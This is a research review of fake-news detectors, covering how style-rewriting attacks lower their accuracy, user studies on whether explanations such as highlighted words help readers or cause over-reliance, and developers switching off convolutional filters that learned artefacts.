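| Style cue added by rewriting | Five trained detectors | Trained detectors with the best remedy | Two untrained language models |
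|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77–80% | | 54–59% |
| General rewriting | 11–23% | 36–49% | 53–55% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9–19% | 40–51% | 52–53% |
| Formal or informal tone | 7–15% | 53–63% | 54–56% |
| Simple or complex words | 6–16% | 57–68% | 54–57% |

The trained detectors had mostly learned the sentiment cue. After training on texts with added sentiment, the DeBERTa classifier became better at recognising sentiment in unrelated texts. The untrained language models' accuracy hardly changed, but it was already low.

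The 6% accuracy shows that the detectors relied more on style than on content when both predicted the label. It doesn't mean that a detector would fail this badly on ordinary news, where style is never a perfect guide to the label and rarely reverses completely. A convolutional network would probably also rely more on style, since its training rewards any phrase that separates the classes.

Wan and colleagues also tested cues already in the data, by splitting the articles so that the connection between subjective wording and the label reversed. The results were much more mixed, with the DeBERTa classifier's accuracy falling on eight datasets, staying the same on five and rising on three. How much a detector depends on natural differences in style therefore has to be measured for each corpus.

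Their remedy is to have a language model paraphrase every text, summarise its facts or make the cue neutral before both training and testing. The table shows each detector's result with the method that worked best for it. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but with sentiment and general rewriting most detectors were still wrong more often than right, so the cue had not disappeared.

Removing style also doesn't give a detector facts it lacks. Wan and colleagues built a dataset called NQ-Misinfo from questions with known answers. A true item might state that people were last on the Moon in December 1972, and a false one would give a wrong answer in the same kind of sentence. Detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

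### News rewritten by language models

A language model can now rewrite an article in another style for a few cents, a job that used to take a skilled writer. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023) introduced a widely used test in which a language model rewrites real news in the style of the tabloid *National Enquirer* and fake news in the style of CNN.

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) changed the sentiment instead, making real articles negative and fake ones positive. On 90 PolitiFact articles, the F-score of a trained RoBERTa classifier fell from 0.81 to 0.60. The F-score of SheepDog, a detector trained to ignore publishers' styles, fell from 0.90 to 0.78. Altered facts may explain some of this loss, because an expert found that three of ten negative rewrites had changed a fact, often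 in a quotation.

The expert found no changed facts in ten neutral rewrites, yet neutral rewriting made fake news pass as real more often than positive or negative rewriting did. An untrained Llama model correctly identified 22 of the 45 fake articles before rewriting. It classified ten of those 22 as real after a neutral rewrite, four after a positive one and two after a negative one.

Tahmasebi and colleagues then trained a detector on neutral rewrites and also neutralised each new article before classifying it. The detector's F-score on the neutral PolitiFact articles was 0.88, so emotional tone is not the only signal in that dataset. The remaining signal could be the subject of the articles or the language model's knowledge of the events, rather than a subtler mark of deception.

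In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested three small language models without training them on the task. When rewriting swapped the publishers' styles, average accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, but the models remained just as confident. On the most damaging version of each test, they were right only 31% to 41% of the time.

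In a separate comparison, sensational and emotional rewrites caused nearly all the damage, and neutral ones caused little. Singh and colleagues suspect that sensational wording makes every article look fake. They point out that a single language model, GPT-3.5, wrote all the rewrites. They also did not check whether the rewrites would be harder to classify by topic. If so, the problem would be unusual text in general, not a confusion of style with truth.

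Larger models may depend less on style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reports a test with 50 real entertainment articles, rewritten to read more like hard news. If the gossipy style had caused the false alarms, the rewriting should have reduced them:

| Model | Called fake before | Called fake after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2 |
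| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 1 |

The rewriting did not reduce them for any of the four models. The samples are too small to show that it made things worse. The test also included no fake articles, so it can't show whether these models would be more likely to miss a false story written in a sober style.

### What a highlighted phrase allows someone to say

If a network classifies an article as fake and the decision is traced to "the shocking truth", a fair description is "this phrase resembles the low-credibility training articles". Anyone with the training data can check this by counting how often phrases in each class activate the filter as strongly. The word "training" is necessary because the pattern may not hold for other publishers. "Low-credibility" is more accurate than "false" because the label is usually based on the publisher's record.

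The same phrase would produce the same activation in an article in which every claim was correct, so the trace does not justify saying "this phrase shows that the article is false" or "the writer is trying to deceive you". Saying "this is the false part" would be even less justified, because "the shocking truth" contains no claim that anyone could check.

The network's probability needs similar care. Suppose half the training articles were fake, and 77% of the articles to which the network gives a 77% probability really do have the "fake" label. If only 5% of the articles that someone reads come from comparable low-credibility publishers, the odds for an article with this score are

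$$\frac{0.77}{0.23} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.18$$

This corresponds to a probability of about 15%, even if each group's style is the same as in the training data. If articles are labeled by publisher, that is the probability that the article comes from a low-credibility publisher. The probability that a particular claim in it is false could be higher or lower.

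## Whether phrase explanations help readers and developers

A traced phrase can describe a network's calculation exactly and still be useless to the person looking at it. It is useful to a reader if it helps them judge an article, and to a developer if it helps them find and fix faults in the network.

### Credibility scores with explanations

In *When classification accuracy is not enough*, Przybyla and Soto (2021) built a browser extension that scores the credibility of a news story and explains the score with interactive charts. They adapted two classifiers for it, a linear model that weights each measure of writing style and a recurrent network. Neither is convolutional, so there are no filters to trace.

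In two user studies, people judged stories significantly more accurately after using the tool, and they were more confident. The studies compared these judgements with ones people made before seeing any part of the tool, so the gain could come from the score alone. The recurrent network did better on test data, but participants seemed to find the style model easier to interpret. This trade-off doesn't show that interpretability matters more than accuracy. The Chrome store listing for the extension, *Credibilator*, describes the score as a page's similarity to known trustworthy or fake news sources, which is a fair account of what such a classifier measures.

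*XFake* (Yang, Pentyala and colleagues, 2019) came closer to showing readers the phrases a convolutional network relies on. It rates short political claims from PolitiFact by combining three classifiers. The first uses attributes such as the speaker and the occasion, the second uses the wording, and the third uses eight simple measures such as the share of adjectives. The wording classifier has filters that cover one, two or three words, so it can produce a separate explanation for each length. The display shades important words more darkly and shows a word's score when the reader points at it. For one claim that XFake rated 76% likely to be fake, it highlighted "invited" and "Russia".

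These scores are harder to link to a phrase than a trace in Kim's network, because the wording classifier also uses self-attention, which relates each word to all the others. The third classifier is a worse problem because it judged only 53.2% of the roughly 510 claims used to tune the system correctly. That is hardly better than guessing, since about half the claims were false. Yet this classifier supplied 28% of the final score and had its own chart of reasons, which gave readers no way to tell that those reasons were nearly worthless.

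Yang and colleagues tested XFake with 147 crowd workers. The explanations helped people understand the system and predict its behavior, but took extra time to read. The researchers give no figures for either effect.

### The Delft experiment

Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, give much more detail. At Delft University of Technology, they asked 375 people to rate four statements each on a scale of 1 to 100, which they divided into four bands from "not credible" to "credible". One group saw only the statements. The other five also received an AI system's assessment, which covered the probability that the statement was true, how many web articles supported or opposed it, and how credible those sources were. The groups differed in how they received this information:

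| Form of explanation | Statements placed in the right band |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and audio | 55.3% |
| Audio | 55.6% |

Readers given any form of explanation except charts alone did clearly better than readers given no support. But the AI's verdict was correct for every statement, so someone who copied it without reading the explanation would have scored 100%. No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so it is impossible to tell how much the explanations added. The charts also seem to have left out the sentence that stated the verdict, which may be why they helped least.

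Participants' accuracy rose from 35.5% on their first statement to 63.2% on their fourth. They had probably learned to go along with the system, since four statements are too few to make someone a better judge of credibility. None of the explanations highlighted words in the statement, so the experiment provides little evidence about traced phrases.

### When the verdict is wrong

Studies that show only correct verdicts can't detect over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines this as accepting an AI's output when it is incorrect, or leaving a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate. Even a study that includes wrong verdicts can miss it by reporting only average accuracy. In this invented example, readers choose between "fake" and "real", so rejecting a wrong verdict makes them right:

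| | Agree with right verdicts | Agree with wrong verdicts | Readers' accuracy if 80% of verdicts are right | If 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 80% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Explanation that persuades | 90% | 75% | 77% | 57.5% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 80% | 35% | 77% | 72.5% |

Both explanations look equally helpful when the classifier is good. But if the classifier does no better than guessing on articles from unfamiliar publishers, the persuasive explanation leaves readers worse off than the verdict alone. Several of the news classifiers described earlier dropped to about that level of accuracy on new sources.

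*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) found signs of such persuasion among 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists. The researchers prepared the explanations by hand and presented them as an AI's. The explanations highlighted statements worth checking in one colour and emotional language in another, and some versions also included a written justification. The written justifications improved the crowd workers' performance but not the journalists', although with 27 journalists only a large effect would have shown up. Explanations also increased trust in the system and could lead crowd workers to trust it blindly when it was wrong.

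Yao (2026) tested highlighted words more directly in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis from Leiden University. Participants judged short news-style items, saw an AI's advice, and judged the items again. Some saw only a verdict, while others also saw words highlighted according to their SHAP scores. In both groups, the final answer matched wrong advice about 61% of the time. Yao had expected highlights to increase agreement with wrong advice, but they made no noticeable difference. The 61% overstates reliance on the advice, because some participants had chosen the wrong answer before they saw it.

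When Yao also revealed the highlighted words in sequence, participants switched to the wrong answer less often. When a cue meant to discourage blind agreement was added, their final answers agreed less often with wrong advice, but possibly with right advice too. The study had few items with wrong advice, so the evidence for these differences is weak.

In another study, highlighting words made people agree with the AI less often. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, several of whom also developed XFake, asked crowd workers to pick 12 true stories to share from a queue in which half were fake. The AI assistant was right about 75% of the stories. Participants who saw heatmaps of important words agreed with it 51% of the time, compared with about 70% in the groups with other explanations or none. They also rated its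 accuracy lower than the other groups did, at 46% on average, and were the worst at guessing its next verdict.

Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps helped people avoid overtrust by showing them that the assistant relied on keywords. This is plausible, and people are right to be wary of a classifier that reacts to a few words. But the agreement figures combine right and wrong verdicts, so the heatmap group may have rejected good advice as readily as bad. Participants also had to click to see the assistant's verdict, and a story counted as agreement only if they had done so. The heatmap group looked less often than the group that saw every type of explanation, so some of its lower agreement may reflect indifference rather than distrust.

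The explanations also didn't clearly improve which stories people chose to share. With all the explanations, 75% of the shared stories were true, compared with 68% without any AI, but the improvement over the AI's verdict alone was not significant. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, found something similar among 1,473 Americans. Warnings made people more discerning about what they would share, with or without an explanation, and there was only suggestive evidence that explanations made the warnings more effective.

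Even a real improvement may not last once readers no longer have the tool. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), conversations with a persuasive AI immediately raised people's accuracy by 21%, but by the fourth week their independent judgement was 15.3% worse than at the start. Conversations are much more persuasive than a few coloured words, so these figures don't apply to highlights. The result is still a reason for researchers to also test readers some weeks later, without the tool.

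### Naming a signal instead of a verdict

One way to discourage blind agreement is to withhold the verdict. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, did this with 213 participants, who each judged eight claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o wrote explanations of what the wording, or the speaker and context, suggested about each claim:

| Explanation | Participants' accuracy |
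|---|---|
| None | 57.7% |
| Wording | 73.1% |
| Speaker and context | 70.6% |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% |

The participants had no overall verdict to copy, but each explanation still supported either the view that the claim was true or the view that it was misleading, so its value depends on whether it supports the right one. In the larger pool from which Gong and colleagues drew the claims, GPT-4o's verdicts were right only 67% of the time, and 44% of the time when its two explanations agreed. Participants were very unlikely to reach 85% by following explanations that unreliable, so the selected claims almost certainly came with better ones.

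Participants rated the conflicting pairs as more useful than either explanation alone, although they judged claims less accurately with them. Readers' opinions are therefore a poor way to choose between designs. Gong and colleagues also note that a comment on wording can mislead, as when an explanation calls a reasonable statement about the fear and sorrow of the pandemic misleading because of its emotive language.

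The browser assistant that Milner and colleagues describe goes further, because most of its text labels don't indicate whether a claim is true. It highlights sentences that may contain a persuasion technique and names the technique when the user points at one. A slider sets how confident the classifier must be before it highlights anything. For topic and genre, the tool instead highlights the sentences the classifier gave the most attention, but attention does not reliably show what determined the output.

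Readers can check a specific label such as "loaded language" by looking at the sentence it was applied to, but they can't check a "fake" verdict just by reading the article. A specific label also makes it more informative to trace a classification back to a phrase. If developers trained a convolutional network to recognise loaded language, the traced phrase would be an example of loaded language, whereas in a network trained on publishers' reputations, the same phrase would only correlate with the label.

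The reader still has to decide what the signal means for the article's credibility, and may treat every highlight as a reason to distrust the article. The classifier for persuasion techniques is also weak, so many labels will be missing or wrong. However, a reader can catch a wrong label more easily than a wrong verdict.

Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a fact-checkers' conference. Satisfaction with the assistant averaged 3.56 out of 5, and about 61% used it often or very often. In separate sessions, professionals tried it on real material, and their comments led the developers to add pop-ups explaining what each classifier measures. This is good evidence that fact-checkers use such signals in their work, but it doesn't show whether the signals make their judgements more accurate.

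### Switching off filters

Developers, unlike readers, can act on an explanation by changing the network. FIND, the system by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues that displays a filter's phrases as a word cloud, also lets people switch filters off. Their networks had 30 filters, ten each for two-, three- and four-word phrases. For each word cloud, ten crowd workers said which class it suggested, if any. If the majority's answer didn't match the class the filter favoured, the program set the filter's output weights to zero. It then retrained the remaining output weights on the original data and left the filters unchanged.

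Their first experiment tested whether people can judge filters from word clouds. The researchers trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some filters would be poor, and ranked the filters by the workers' answers. Switching off the ten best-rated filters reduced performance considerably, while switching off the ten worst-rated slightly improved it. In networks that sorted products into categories, even the worst-rated filters were slightly useful.

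The experiment most relevant to news concerned dataset shift, where the texts a classifier meets in use differ from its training texts. The networks learned to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of online discussions. Many of the filters for atheism had learned the names of people who wrote or appeared in those discussions, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". The workers' answers switched off an average of 14.3 of the 30 filters. These are the F-scores, averaged over both classes and three networks:

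| Test texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the same collection | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Web pages on the same two subjects | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The networks lost a little accuracy on familiar texts and gained more on new ones, as one would expect after removing an artefact. In a second test, six filters were removed from networks trained on clothing reviews, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occurred in positive reviews. The networks' average score on reviews of other products and businesses rose, but by less than in the first test, because most of their filters were already relevant.

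People's sense of what is relevant can also preserve a bias. The workers' choices reduced the difference in errors between men and women in networks that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', but increased gender bias in networks that detected abusive language. Some filters in the abuse detectors responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept them because the abuse was relevant. One annotator then switched off every filter that involved gender words, 18 of 30 on average. This reduced the bias on most measures but lowered the F-scores by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on another.

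### Would it work for news?

None of FIND's tasks involved news credibility. People could easily identify a concentrated artefact like "this content" as something to remove, since few would consider it a sign of truth or falsehood. Switching off the filters that respond to it would be quicker than O'Brien's approach of cleaning the articles and retraining. But the artefact would still be in the training data, and retraining the output weights on that data could increase the weight of any remaining filter that responds to it.

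Phrases that seem relevant are harder to judge. Most people can tell whether "delicious" is praise, but they don't know whether "said on Tuesday" indicates accurate reporting. They would probably keep the filter that detects it because the phrase sounds like journalism, even if the network had only learned to recognise Reuters. It would be safer to ask whether a phrase could identify a publisher or a subject, as the annotator asked about gender, than whether it seems relevant. But removing the filters for such phrases might also remove most of the network's accuracy, and an artefact spread across many phrases would survive in the ones nobody suspects.

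The result needs testing on publishers absent from the training data, because accuracy on familiar ones may fall even when the repair works. A useful control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen filters. The labour is manageable for a small network, since 128 filters with ten people per word cloud require 1,280 answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues warn that larger models require far more work, and that a filter that responds to several families of phrases is hard to repair if only one of them is harmful.

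### Can an unfaithful explanation be useful?

An explanation can improve people's decisions without describing the model. People wrote the justifications in Schmitt and colleagues' study, so the justifications could not describe any model's calculation, yet they still helped crowd workers. But they could draw on facts from outside the article, including material from fact-checking websites. A short fact-check next to the article would offer the same facts without being presented as an explanation of a classifier.

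A highlighted phrase adds no such facts, because its words are already in the article. The highlight adds information about how the model used those words. If that information is false, the highlight only draws the reader's attention to certain words, and a random highlight might do that just as well.

An unfaithful explanation may not even win people's trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations as they guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. However, participants mostly relied on their own intuition, and people may have firmer opinions about songs than about unfamiliar news.

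An unfaithful explanation can lead a developer to change the wrong part of a network. Suppose the network relies on a photo credit, but the display highlights "the shocking truth". The developer will leave the filter that detects the photo credit in place and may switch off a harmless one. Faithfulness tests can catch the error before anyone changes the network.

When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated their first experiment with recurrent networks, people's ratings were a poorer guide to which features mattered. These networks have no max-pooled phrases to display, so the researchers had to make the word clouds by a less direct method. They suspect that the clouds did not accurately show what the features detected.
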